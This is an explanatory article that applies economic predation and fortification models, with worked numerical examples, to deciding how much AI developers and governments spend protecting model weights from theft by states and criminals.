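# Predation and fortification models, and how much to spend on protecting AI model weights

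## What are predation and fortification models, and why apply them to AI model weights?

Predation and fortification models are economic models of property that courts and police do not fully protect. A defender produces something valuable and decides how much to spend guarding it. A predator divides its resources between producing things itself and trying to take what the defender has made. The solution to such a model is how much each side spends, and how much the defender keeps, when both pursue their own interest.

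Economists developed these models to study conflict and insecure property, but their structure also fits the newer problem of protecting AI model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. An AI developer, its government, or both together must decide how much to spend on keeping the weights from others, chiefly foreign states and the rivals those states support.

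Fortification is spending that protects the defender's output but can't be used to attack. For model weights, it includes access controls, hardened servers and staff vetting. Spending on offensive weapons only helps to take another's output, and here it means spending on espionage and computer intrusion.

### Producing and taking in economic theory

Most economic theory assumes that people make a living by producing and trading. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey *Economics of Conflict* (2006), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1954 model was the first in which people could also choose to seize what others had produced. Haavelmo thought this choice mattered for understanding economic development, but few colleagues agreed, and the survey finds that this part of his work had no discernible impact.

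The idea returned in the 1980s, largely through Jack Hirshleifer. In his 1988 model, each side splits its resources between production and fighting. Total income depends on how much all sides put into production, and its division depends on how much each puts into fighting relative to the others. In 1992, Stergios Skaperdas modeled two parties with no enforceable property rights. He found that they might still not arm if fighting was ineffective enough, and that the less productive party could end up with more power because it gave up less output when it armed.

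In those models, one stock of arms served for both attack and defence. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim separated offensive weapons from fortifications in their 1995 "swords or plowshares" model. This separation suits model weights well because a developer that secures its servers gains no ability to steal anyone else's model, so its security spending doesn't threaten others the way a country's spending on tanks does.

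### The contest function

Any such model needs a rule that turns both sides' spending into a result. The rule is the contest function. In the form that this line of work uses for a defender and an attacker, the share of output that the defender keeps is

p = h / (h + θz)

where h is fortification, z is attack, and θ (theta) is attack effectiveness: how much one unit of attack counts against one unit of fortification. Take h = 20, z = 10 and θ = 2, numbers that serve purely as an illustration. Ten units of attack then count as twenty, and the defender keeps 20 / (20 + 20), or half.

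Raising fortification from 20 to 40 lifts the share kept from 50 to 67 percent. Another 20 units lift it to 75 percent, and 20 more to 80, so each equal increase adds less than the one before. The share depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, so if both sides double their spending, it doesn't change and the extra money is wasted.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write the rule with a weight φ (phi) between 0 and 1 on the defender's spending and 1 − φ on the attacker's. With simple proportional spending, this is the same formula, with θ = (1 − φ)/φ. The weight φ is the defender's chance of winning when both sides spend equally. A θ of 2 corresponds to a φ of one third, so the attacker is more likely to win at equal spending. According to the survey, defenders typically, though not always, have the advantage, but whether that holds for computer intrusion has to be measured.

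For a harvest, p can be a literal share, because raiders may carry off some sacks and leave the rest. A thief who wants to run a model needs the whole file, so for weights p is better read as the chance that an attempted theft fails. The arithmetic is the same as long as the defender cares only about the average outcome.

### Equilibrium and the order of moves

The best amount to spend on fortification depends on how much the attacker spends, and vice versa. An equilibrium is a pair of spending levels at which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

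Who chooses first can matter a lot. As another illustration, suppose the contested property is worth 100 to each side, a unit of spending costs 1, and θ is one half. If both sides choose at the same time, each spends about 22 in equilibrium. The defender keeps two thirds of the value on average, about 67, and has 44 left after paying for fortification. The predator gains 33 and spends 22, so attacking leaves it 11 better off.

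Now suppose the defender moves first and the predator sees how much it spends. If the defender spends 50, any attack would lose the predator money on average. An attack of 10, for example, would count as 5 against 50, giving the predator a 9 percent chance at a prize of 100. That chance is worth about 9, less than the 10 spent. The predator therefore does best by spending nothing, and the defender ends with 100 − 50 = 50. This is more than the 44 it had before, even though its security budget has more than doubled.

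That outcome cannot be an equilibrium when both sides choose at once. If the predator spent nothing, the defender would gain by cutting its fortification almost to zero, and attacking would become worthwhile again. Moving first helps the defender because the predator can see that the money is already committed. Economists call a game in which one side moves first a Stackelberg game, and Hirshleifer had already solved his 1988 model both this way and with simultaneous choices.

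The example fixes the prize at 100. In the fuller models, the parties produce what they contest, so using resources to guard output reduces the amount of output there is to guard. For AI, it is plausible that the defender moves first, since a developer builds much of its security before any particular intruder arrives. It is less clear that the intruder can see how strong that security is.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

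The American research organisation RAND (2024) chose to focus on protecting weights because they combine everything that is expensive about building a model: computing power, training data and improvements in the algorithms. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, someone who already has them needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are old by now, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using one attracts thieves.

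Stealing model weights saves a thief more than the cost of the final training run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that the thief also bypasses the underlying research, and that a rival state could erase what may be years of technological advantage through such a theft.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests and ban accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that users can bypass the safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download, making those safeguards "effectively meaningless". A thief with a stolen copy could do the same, which gives governments a reason to care about theft even where the developer's commercial loss is small.

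Some features of weights favour the defender. The files of leading models run to terabytes, as RAND notes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to spot than the loss of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. But customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the company cannot simply keep the weights offline.

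### Who might steal weights

Possible thieves range from curious amateurs to intelligence agencies, and protection that stops an amateur does little against an intelligence agency. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, to sort attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

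| Level | Attackers whom the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND describes the classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the target. The same agency might fail with an ordinary operation and succeed once its government decides that the target justifies years of work. In the models, the predator chooses z, and a more valuable prize justifies a larger z.

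The predator in the economic models most resembles the states in the last two rows, which can spend money on their own AI research or on espionage against someone else's. Criminals want something they can sell, which doesn't have to be weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes groups that steal credentials for AI services and resell the access, running up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day for some victims.

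### Thefts on the public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks were breaches of trust more than break-ins, because the companies had already shared the models with outsiders.

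Events in 2026 came closer to theft without clearly changing that record. In October intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company said the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Unfinished models belonging to a hosting company's customers are very different from the finished weights of a leading developer, but criminals did get into systems where weights are stored.

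Other well-known cases involve different property. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files, and a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts that the files concerned the hardware and software of Google's data centres for training large models, and that the judge later overturned a separate conviction for economic espionage. In September, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that American officials had accused Chinese firms of copying AI technology through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation produces an imitation without taking the original weights. It matters here mainly as an alternative to theft, since a predator with a cheap substitute has less reason to pay for an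 intrusion.

That autumn Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked five American developers for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper wrote in a Reuters report on Khanna's letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known, though none of these 2026 reports identifies a confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished frontier weights.

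It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded thefts is. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may prefer not to disclose it. There may be no thefts on record because protection has worked, because nobody has tried very hard yet, or because thefts have gone undetected.

### What the models can supply

The thin record of thefts is one reason to turn to theory. An insurer sets a premium by multiplying how often a loss happens by how much it costs, but there is no usable frequency for thefts of frontier weights. Even a good count of past thefts would be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers respond to the defences they find. The burglary rate on a street of unlocked houses, for example, would not predict the rate after everyone fitted locks. Predation models treat the attacker's effort as a choice that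 depends on the defence and the prize, which is presumably how a state decides whether to mount an operation.

With that in place, a model can show whether security spending should rise or fall when, for example, a copy becomes more valuable to the predator or intrusion becomes cheaper. It can also identify the conditions under which fortification makes attack pointless, as the 50 units did in the illustration above.

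A predation and fortification model cannot produce a budget in dollars without outside measurements of what the weights are worth to each side, what attacks cost, and how effective a unit of attack is against a unit of protection. This last quantity, θ, may be the hardest to measure. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, writing in 2006, knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for conflict. The defender's chance of keeping the weights depends heavily on θ. With fortification at 20 and attack at 10, that chance is 80 percent if θ is one half and 33 percent if θ is 4.

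## How does the "swords or plowshares" model work?

Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) models how secure a claim to property is when its owner has to protect it. Security depends on how each party divides its resources between production, offensive weapons and fortifications. Grossman and Kim focused on what they called a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody buys offensive weapons and property is fully secure.

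In some earlier models, a defender cannot act first to deter a predator. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, point out that in the work of Usher, and of Moselle and Polak, everyone decides at the same time whether to produce or to prey on others, taking everyone else's decision as given.

The 1996 paper also contrasts economic predators with biological ones. A wolf can't produce its own food, but the predator in an economic model will turn to production if that yields more. A defender therefore only has to make attack less rewarding than the predator's other options, not impossible.

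### Two parties that can both guard and attack

Yoshiaki Azuma, who studied under Grossman at Brown University, restates the model closely in *領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差* (東, 2012) and applies it to territorial disputes between neighbouring countries. He says the 1995 paper implicitly gives both parties the same technologies for producing, defending and attacking. His own version lets these differ between the parties.

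Each of the two countries starts with a stock of resources, which represents the economic value of its territory. It can put resources into production, fortifying its own territory, and attacking its neighbour's, so a country can be both defender and predator. Each tries to maximise the sum of what it produces and what it holds of the two territories at the end.

The countries first choose their fortifications. Each then sees what the other has built, decides how much to spend on attack, and puts the rest of its resources into production. The contest function introduced above, p = h / (h + θz), applies to each territory separately.

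Fighting also destroys a fraction β (beta) of whatever an attacker wins, and the attacker receives only the rest. If a country loses 20 percent of its territory and β is one half, its neighbour gains the equivalent of 10 percent.

A contest function gives the result of a struggle without describing how it happens. Grossman calls it a black box in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, since it could cover a violent fight or a division that one side accepts under threat of force. This generality is convenient for model weights, because the same formula can represent theft through a bribed employee or a network intrusion, as long as more effort by the thief raises the chance of success and more protection lowers it.

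*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes a spiral in which a state that arms to protect itself can alarm its neighbours, especially when attack has the advantage. Even states with little interest in anyone else's territory may then attack out of fear. Fortifications don't set off this spiral because they can't be used to attack.

### When neither side attacks

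To solve the game, start with the decision to attack. An attack costs a country whatever the same resources would have produced at home. If its neighbour has fortified enough, even the first small unit of attack brings in less than that, and each further unit brings in less still. The smallest fortification that has this effect is the deterrence level. In Azuma's version it is

deterrence level = (1 − β) × θ × value of the territory ÷ attacker's productivity

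where productivity means output per unit of resources. As an illustration, suppose that each territory is worth 100, productivity is 1 in both countries, θ is one quarter and fighting destroys nothing. The deterrence level is then 25.

A country that can afford the deterrence level may still prefer to stop short of it, because fortification uses up resources that could go into production. With equal technologies, Azuma's results imply that a country fortifies all the way if

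2(1 − β)θ ≤ 1

So when fighting destroys nothing, a country is fully secure only if a unit of attack counts for no more than half a unit of fortification (θ ≤ 1/2). If fighting destroys half of what changes hands, θ can be as high as 1. When the condition holds for both countries, neither attacks, which is called the nonaggressive equilibrium. When it fails, each country keeps only the fraction 1 / (2(1 − β)θ) of its territory. For example, each keeps half if θ is 1 and fighting destroys nothing.

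Azuma stresses that Grossman and Kim's countries interact only once, and that the order of moves is enough to keep this peace without any threat of future retaliation. Economists often explain restraint between rivals by assuming instead that they meet repeatedly, so that an attack would be punished later.

Azuma shows that if the countries made all their choices at once, both would always attack and neither would ever be fully secure. In the illustration, each would put 16 into fortification and 16 into attack. Each would lose a fifth of its own territory and win a fifth of its neighbour's, ending with territory worth 100 and output of 68. When fortification comes first, each spends 25 on it and nothing on attack, and still ends with territory worth 100, but with output of 75. As in the earlier example with a fixed prize, heavier fortification is worth the resources when it comes first.

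Azuma also credits the 1995 paper with the finding that heavy destruction makes countries choose full deterrence. Another finding he credits to it is that when territory is more valuable, both sides spend proportionally more on the contest but end up with the same shares. If the same held for AI models, a developer whose model doubled in value would need to double its fortification to stay as safe as before.

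Azuma adds that a productive neighbour is easier to deter, because attacking means giving up production. With θ at 1 and no destruction, full security is impossible between equally productive countries, but a defender will choose full deterrence if the potential attacker is twice as productive. Azuma infers that a country whose productivity growth slows sharply may push harder for its neighbour's territory. By the same reasoning, a state whose own AI research is going well gives up more when it moves skilled people into espionage, and a chip shortage that held back its research would make theft relatively more attractive.

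### Other reasons why property can be secure

In his 2001 article, Grossman returned to the question with a model in which two equal parties simultaneously choose how much effort to put into production, defence and attack. Each keeps the fraction 1 / (1 + θ) of its own property, so neither is fully secure. If θ is one half, for example, each party keeps two thirds of its own property and takes a third of the other's. Both end up with as much property as they started with, so the effort they put into attack and defence is wasted.

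Grossman thought this described ordinary life poorly. People rarely challenge each other's claims to personal possessions, and most international borders go unchallenged most of the time. He considered four changes to the model that could explain why such challenges are uncommon.

One explanation Grossman considered for secure property was a fixed cost that an attacker must incur before it can take anything. If this cost is large compared with the prize, the owner is safe without any fortification, but Grossman doubted that such large costs were common enough to explain all secure property. They may matter more for model weights, since an attacker could need months of preparation before stealing any files from a well-guarded company.

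He also considered legal ownership and informal norms of respect for property, which can add to the owner's own protection. But property seems secure even in some places without such institutions. Repeated dealings can let people make credible promises to leave each other alone, though some property is safe even from people the owner will never deal with again. Neither institutions nor repeated dealings would do much to protect an AI developer from a foreign intelligence agency, which can usually ignore the developer's courts and may gain more from one successful theft than from years of good relations.

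The remaining case is deterrence, and Grossman cites the 1995 paper as his example. Deterrence requires a sufficiently small θ and a fortification that the owner chooses before the attacker acts and can't reverse afterwards. Under these conditions, nearly everyone spends something on protection and few people attack. Grossman points out that this fits everyday crime, since everyone takes some trouble to protect property from theft but relatively few people become burglars.

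### A one-sided version

A developer guarding its weights is usually not trying to steal a foreign government's AI models, so the swords or plowshares model can be simplified to have one side only defend and the other only attack. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) also fixes the roles in advance. One family line owns wealth and can fortify it, and another can arm itself to take that wealth.

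The version below is simplified for illustration and has one defender and one predator. It keeps the order of moves, the contest function and the destruction from the two-country model, but the predator can seize only what the defender produces. Grossman and Kim did not prove its formulas.

The defender has resources R, which for an AI developer would include money, staff time and computing power. It puts h into fortification and the rest into production, so its output is R − h. The predator sees h and then chooses an attack z. For each unit of attack, the predator gives up one unit of output from its own production. The predator is well funded, meaning that it always has enough resources to make the attack it prefers.

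The predator seizes the fraction θz / (h + θz) of the defender's output, and fighting destroys a fraction β of what it seizes. Its profit is therefore

(1 − β)(R − h) × θz / (h + θz) − z

It helps to write κ (kappa) for the product (1 − β)θ, which measures how effective attack is after allowing for destruction. The predator's profit then becomes

z × [κ(R − h) / (h + θz) − 1]

The square bracket is the average profit on each unit of attack. A larger attack makes the bracket smaller, because z appears in the bottom of the fraction. The bracket is therefore at its largest when the attack is tiny, where it is close to κ(R − h) / h − 1. If that number is zero or less, no attack of any size makes a profit and the predator stays out. This happens when

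h ≥ κ(R − h)

Solving for h gives the deterrence level for this version, which is κ / (1 + κ) of the defender's resources, R. That is one fifth of R when κ is 1/4 and four fifths when κ is 4.

Now suppose that the defender spends less than this. The predator adds to its attack until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs. By a little calculus, that point comes when (h + θz)² = κ(R − h)h. Putting this into the contest function gives the share of output that the defender keeps:

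p = √[h / (κ(R − h))]

Multiplying the share by the output R − h gives the amount kept, √[h(R − h) / κ]. This already allows for the predator's response, so the defender can simply choose the h that makes it largest. κ scales the amount kept but doesn't change the best h. Because h and R − h always add up to R, their product is largest when they are equal, at h = R/2. As long as some attack is coming, the defender gains by raising fortification towards half of R.

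If κ is at most 1, the deterrence level, κ / (1 + κ) of R, is no more than half of R. The defender reaches it while extra fortification is still worthwhile, and the attacks stop. More spending would reduce output without making the remaining output safer, so the defender spends exactly the deterrence level and keeps everything it produces.

If κ is above 1, the deterrence level is more than half of R, so the defender's best choice is toleration. It puts half of R into fortification, accepts some theft, and keeps the fraction 1/√κ of its output.

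The dividing line of κ = 1 allows deterrence over a wider range than the one in the two-country model, where equally productive countries deter each other only if κ is at most one half. In the two-country model, the size of the prize is fixed. In the one-sided version, each unit that the defender moves from production to fortification both strengthens the defense and leaves the predator less to seize.

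The two versions differ even more when attack is highly effective. When κ is 4, the one-sided defender still spends half its resources on fortification, but a country in Azuma's version with territory worth 100 would spend only about 6. That country's production is always safe, so each unit it spends on fortification reduces its secure income by a full unit. The one-sided defender, by contrast, gives up output that the predator would partly have taken anyway. An AI company whose value lies almost entirely in its models resembles the one-sided defender. A large company with profitable businesses that thieves can't copy is closer to Azuma's country, and has more reason to limit its security spending when attack is very effective.

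### An example with 100 units of resources

Suppose R is 100 and fighting destroys nothing, so κ equals θ. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of how effective attacks on real AI developers are.

When θ = 0.25, it takes four units of attack to match one unit of fortification, and the deterrence level is 20. If the defender spends 20 on fortification and has an output of 80, the first unit of attack would seize about 0.25/20 of the output, which is worth 1, the same as the attack costs. Every larger attack loses money, so the predator doesn't attack and the defender keeps 80.

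With θ = 4, the defender would have to spend 80 units on fortification to deter the predator, leaving an output of 20. The defender does better by spending 50. The predator then spends 12.5, which counts as 50 in the contest, and takes half of the remaining output, so the defender keeps 25.

The table shows the defender's best choice for these and other values of θ, with figures rounded.

| Attack effectiveness (θ) | Fortification | Output | Attack spending | Output lost | Output kept |
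|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 11 | 33 | 17 |

As attack becomes more effective, the defender's spending on fortification rises until θ reaches 1 and then stays at 50, while the defender keeps less and less. A security budget on its own is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a defender that spends 50 may be losing nothing or most of its output.

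The amount of attack is also a poor measure. Between θ = 4 and θ = 9, the predator's spending falls slightly while the defender's losses rise from 25 to 33, because each unit of attack is more effective.

### Paying for attacks that never come

The top three rows of the table show the model's main lesson. In these rows, the defender spends between a fifth and a half of its resources on fortification and is never attacked. Someone who looked only at past losses might wrongly conclude that this spending was wasted.

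Suppose the accountant persuades the defender facing θ = 0.25 to cut fortification from 20 to 10. Output rises from 80 to 90, but the predator now finds it worthwhile to spend 20 on an attack and takes a third of that output. The defender keeps 60 instead of 80. The extra 10 of fortification had reduced output by 10 but prevented an attack that would have taken 30.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. In a deterrence equilibrium, "the protection worked" and "nobody tried very hard" are both correct explanations, because nobody tries when protection makes theft unprofitable.

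An absence of attacks doesn't show that the spending was well judged, either. A defender that spent 30 against θ = 0.25 would also see no attack, but it would have wasted 10. If no predator existed, the same defender would still see no attack, and it would have wasted all 30. To tell these cases apart, the defender has to find out how an attack would go, for example by hiring skilled testers to attempt a break-in and recording how much effort they need.

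Until it knows that, the defender has to guess, and how much it loses from a wrong guess depends on θ. At θ = 0.25, spending 10 too little lowers the amount kept by 20, while spending 10 too much lowers it by 10, so it is safer to err towards more fortification when defence has a large advantage. At θ = 1, the best spending is 50. A defender that spends 40 keeps about 49, only 1 less than the best it can do, but one that spends 60 keeps 40. Near that borderline, a defender loses more by overspending than by underspending.

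All of this assumes that the predator can see how strong the fortification is. A hidden defence may stop a theft, but it can't discourage a thief from attempting one.

### Why destructive attacks are cheaper to deter

In this model, a more destructive attacker calls for weaker defences. The defender loses everything the predator seizes, including whatever is destroyed in the fight, but the predator gains only what survives. Destruction therefore makes attack less rewarding without increasing the defender's loss from a given seizure.

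In the table's hard case, θ = 4, the defender spent 50 and kept 25. If fighting destroys half of what the predator seizes, κ falls from 4 to 2. The defender still spends 50 and is still attacked, but on a smaller scale, and it keeps about 35. If fighting destroys three quarters, κ falls to 1, the attacks stop, and the defender keeps all 50 units of its output. If it destroys nine tenths, κ falls to 0.4, about 29 units of fortification are enough to deter attacks, and the defender keeps about 71.

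Once κ reaches 1, none of this destruction takes place, because the prospect of it is enough to deter the predator, just as a thief has little reason to grab banknotes that a dye pack will ruin.

The result depends on the predator wanting the property for its own use. A high β would not deter a saboteur, who gains from the damage itself. The model also does not cover attacks that ruin the output the defender keeps. In that case, destruction would hurt the defender as well as deter the predator.

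Theft of model weights is close to the opposite extreme. Copying a file destroys nothing, so β is about zero and the defender gets no help from this effect. Some security measures might have a similar effect. If a developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only on particular chips, a thief might steal the whole file but be unable to use it. This would reduce the predator's expected gain much as a higher β does, while the developer could still use the original.

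## When is it better to accept some theft than to deter it?

In the one-sided example above, the defender tolerated theft only when attack was so effective that deterrence would have taken more than half of the defender's resources. The predator in that example always had enough resources to mount the attack it wanted. Many thieves don't, and a defender facing a thief with few resources may do better to accept some theft, even when it has the resources to stop all of it.

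The 1995 "swords or plowshares" model left out parties that produce nothing and live by attack. Grossman and Kim (1996) included them in *Predation and production*, where a potential predator can produce, buy offensive weapons, or do both. Their examples of pure predators are thieves and robbers, and the Vikings and Mongols at some stages of their histories.

A poor party is the most likely to put all its resources into attack. The first units of attack bring the highest return, and a poor party runs out of resources before the return on further attack falls to the return on production.

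### A predator with a small budget

This example keeps R = 100, θ = 1 and no destruction from the earlier one, but the predator now has only S units to spend. The numbers are again illustrative, not estimates or published results.

The deterrence level is still 50 however small the predator's budget S is, because even the smallest budget covers a first unit of attack. A small budget only limits the damage when the predator attacks.

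Suppose that the defender fortifies by less than 50 and the predator spends all it has on attack. The defender then keeps

(100 − h) × h / (h + S)

More fortification raises the share kept but lowers output. Calculus puts the best balance at the point where h² + 2Sh = 100S, which gives

h = √[S(S + 100)] − S

With S = 10, h is about 23. Output is then 77, and the defender keeps about 70 percent of it, which leaves it with 53.7, compared with 50 under deterrence. The predator spends its whole budget on attack because even the tenth unit brings in about 1.6, compared with 1 from production.

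To find where the defender should switch, put the best h back into the formula for the amount kept. It simplifies to

(√(100 + S) − √S)²

Deterrence leaves 50, so the two choices are equally good when √(100 + S) = √S + √50. Squaring both sides gives 100 + S = S + 2√(50S) + 50, which simplifies to √(50S) = 25, so S = 12.5.

| Predator's budget (S) | Fortification | Output | Output lost | Output kept |
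|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 91 | 9 | 82 |
| 5 | 18 | 82 | 18 | 64 |
| 10 | 23 | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| 12.5, if tolerated | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 12.5, if deterred | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the rows with toleration, the defender loses as much to theft as it spends on fortification, so its total cost is 2h. It should switch to deterrence when that total reaches 50. Its security budget then jumps from 25 to 50, even though the predator has become only slightly richer.

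The defender may not know S. If it spends 23 on fortification because it expects S to be 10, but S is 20, it keeps about 42 instead of 50. If it makes the opposite mistake and spends 50 on deterrence when S is only 10, it ends up less than 4 worse off. But if S is only 1, spending 50 leaves it 32 worse off.

The switching point rises and falls with the deterrence level. It is a quarter of that level as long as θ is no more than 1 and fighting destroys nothing. With θ = 0.25, the deterrence level is 20, and the defender should tolerate only predators with less than 5. Destruction lowers the deterrence level and also narrows the range for toleration. If fighting destroys half of what the predator seizes and θ is 1, the switching point falls from 12.5 to about 4.

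A poor party can also turn to pure predation when neither side moves first. In Wittenberg's *Predatory equilibria* (2022), two players simultaneously choose how much to produce and how much effort to put into claiming a share of their combined output. In one worked case with equally productive players, the poorer one stops producing once the other is about five times as rich. Wittenberg also finds that predation tends to cause the largest losses when the players are fairly evenly matched.

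### When the predator grows richer

A predator that saves some of what it steals won't stay poor. In *Predation and Accumulation*, Grossman and Kim follow the prey and predator dynasties over many generations. Besides fortifying or arming, each generation decides how much of its inherited wealth to consume and how much to invest in productive capital.

While the predator dynasty is poor relative to the prey, the prey tolerates its attacks. Over the generations, the predator's wealth grows relative to the prey's, the prey's property becomes less secure, and the prey adds to its capital more slowly. Eventually the prey's property becomes so insecure that one generation prefers to pay for deterrence.

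That generation is fully secure, but it accumulates capital even more slowly than the generations that tolerated theft, because fortifications use wealth that could have gone into productive capital. So security and growth fall together while the prey tolerates predation, but once the prey deters it, security rises and growth slows further. Because the secure generation comes later, it faces a richer predator, and an observer who compared it with a faster-growing insecure generation might wrongly conclude that security was bad for growth.

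The limited-budget example can model this. Suppose the predator starts with a budget of 5, and its budget in each later round is 60 percent of what it stole in the previous round. The defender has a budget of 100 in every round.

- In the first round, the defender fortifies by 18 and keeps 64.
- In the second, the predator has almost 11, and the defender fortifies by 24 and keeps about 52.
- In the third, the predator has about 14, so the defender pays 50 for deterrence and keeps 50.

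The defender gained 14 in the first round and 2 in the second by waiting instead of stopping the predator while it was weak, because deterrence would have cost 50 in every round. Waiting is harmless here because the spending needed for deterrence doesn't rise as the predator gets richer. If the predator also learned from each theft how to attack more effectively, θ would rise, and deterrence might no longer be feasible by the time the defender wanted it.

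The predator doesn't always grow stronger over time. Coram (2006), in *An asymmetric dynamic struggle between pirates and producers*, models a pirate and a producer who both plan over a fixed period. The pirate takes less early on so that there will be more to take later. If the producer isn't very productive, its resources dwindle while the pirate's grow. If it is productive and wealthy enough, further gains in its productivity reduce both the raiding and the pirate's resources. A defender that grows quickly may therefore never have to switch from accepting some theft to deterring it.

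### How many predators there are and how poor they are

In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, Grossman and Kim replace the single predator with a whole population. Some people, the privileged, have more human capital (skills and education) than the rest and can produce more. The privileged decide together how much effort each producer puts into guarding. Everyone then chooses whether to produce or to prey on the producers.

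The privileged choose between two levels of guarding. The higher level deters everyone. The lower one is just enough to keep the privileged themselves from turning to predation, and at that level all the unprivileged become predators. They choose the higher level, deterrence, if

(unprivileged people per privileged person) ≥ c × (w − 1)

Here w is the ratio of what a privileged person can produce to what an unprivileged person can, and c depends on how many resources guarding takes and how effective predators are. If c is one quarter and w is 2, the privileged choose deterrence when there is at least one unprivileged person for every four of them. If w is only 1.4, with the same c, one for every ten is enough.

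The left side of the condition reflects how much is lost by tolerating predators. When there are few predators, they take little, so it isn't worth making everyone guard heavily to stop them. The right side reflects how much guarding it takes to deter them. People who can produce very little have little to lose by turning to predation, so only heavy guarding will discourage them.

A predator's poverty therefore strengthens the case for tolerating theft in two ways. In the limited-budget example, a poor predator can't do much damage. In the population model, a predator's wealth doesn't affect how much it can steal, but poor predators cost more to deter.

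The condition also implies that a society can have more theft because it has fewer potential thieves. If the number of unprivileged people falls far enough, the privileged stop deterring theft, and the number of predators jumps from zero to everyone who is still unprivileged.

### Why full security can leave people worse off

So far the defender has compared only its own gains and losses. If the predator's income counts too, accepting some theft can be better even when the defender is equally well off either way. If the defender tolerates the predator with 12.5 in the table, the defender keeps 50 and the predator takes 25, for a total of 75. If the defender deters it, the defender still ends up with 50, but the predator produces only 12.5 for itself, for a total of 62.5.

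Grossman and Kim ask a similar question about the population in their model. They call a distribution of human capital Pareto efficient if no feasible redistribution would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Predation wastes the effort people put into guarding and the abilities that predators leave idle. Deterrence eliminates the waste of predators' abilities but requires more guarding.

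If average human capital is low compared with the minimum that everyone is born with, an equal distribution is efficient, and so are some unequal ones in which the privileged deter predation. If the average is high enough, an equal distribution is inefficient, because everyone would consume more if some people had only the minimum and preyed on the others, who tolerated it. The unequal distribution would then be better even by the standard of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare.

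A calculation with their formulas illustrates the size of the effect. Let the minimum be 1 and the average 10, with c at one quarter as before. If human capital is equal, everyone spends effort on guarding and consumes 8. Under the best unequal distribution, everyone, including the predators, consumes almost 9.

These figures come from a limiting case in which output is proportional to human capital. Nearly everyone in that case is a predator living off a few extremely productive people. The reasoning is more useful than the result, which is not a realistic plan for a society. Guarding uses up resources that everyone could consume, whereas little output is lost when people who would have produced very little turn to predation. Grossman and Kim add in a note that the welfare case for tolerating predation would be weaker if predation also destroyed goods.

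In *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality*, Grossman and Kim (2002) reach the stronger result that predators never disappear when each producer guards alone. If there were very few predators, producers would hardly bother to guard, and predation would become worthwhile again. The number of predators per producer can't fall below θ.

With θ at one quarter and average resources of 100, their formulas give everyone an expected consumption of 64 when resources are equal, and 80 when a fifth of the people have no productive resources and prey on the rest. An equal distribution is never efficient in this version. In Grossman's *Producers and Predators* (1998), too, the social cost of predation depends on whether people guard individually or collectively.

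These welfare results offer an AI developer little direct advice. They count what the predator consumes as a benefit to society, which a government protecting a model from a hostile state wouldn't do. They also depend on predators who would otherwise have produced very little, which is a poor description of a state with its own AI laboratories. The lesson that full security can cost more than the losses it prevents still applies.

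### When prosperity attracts attack

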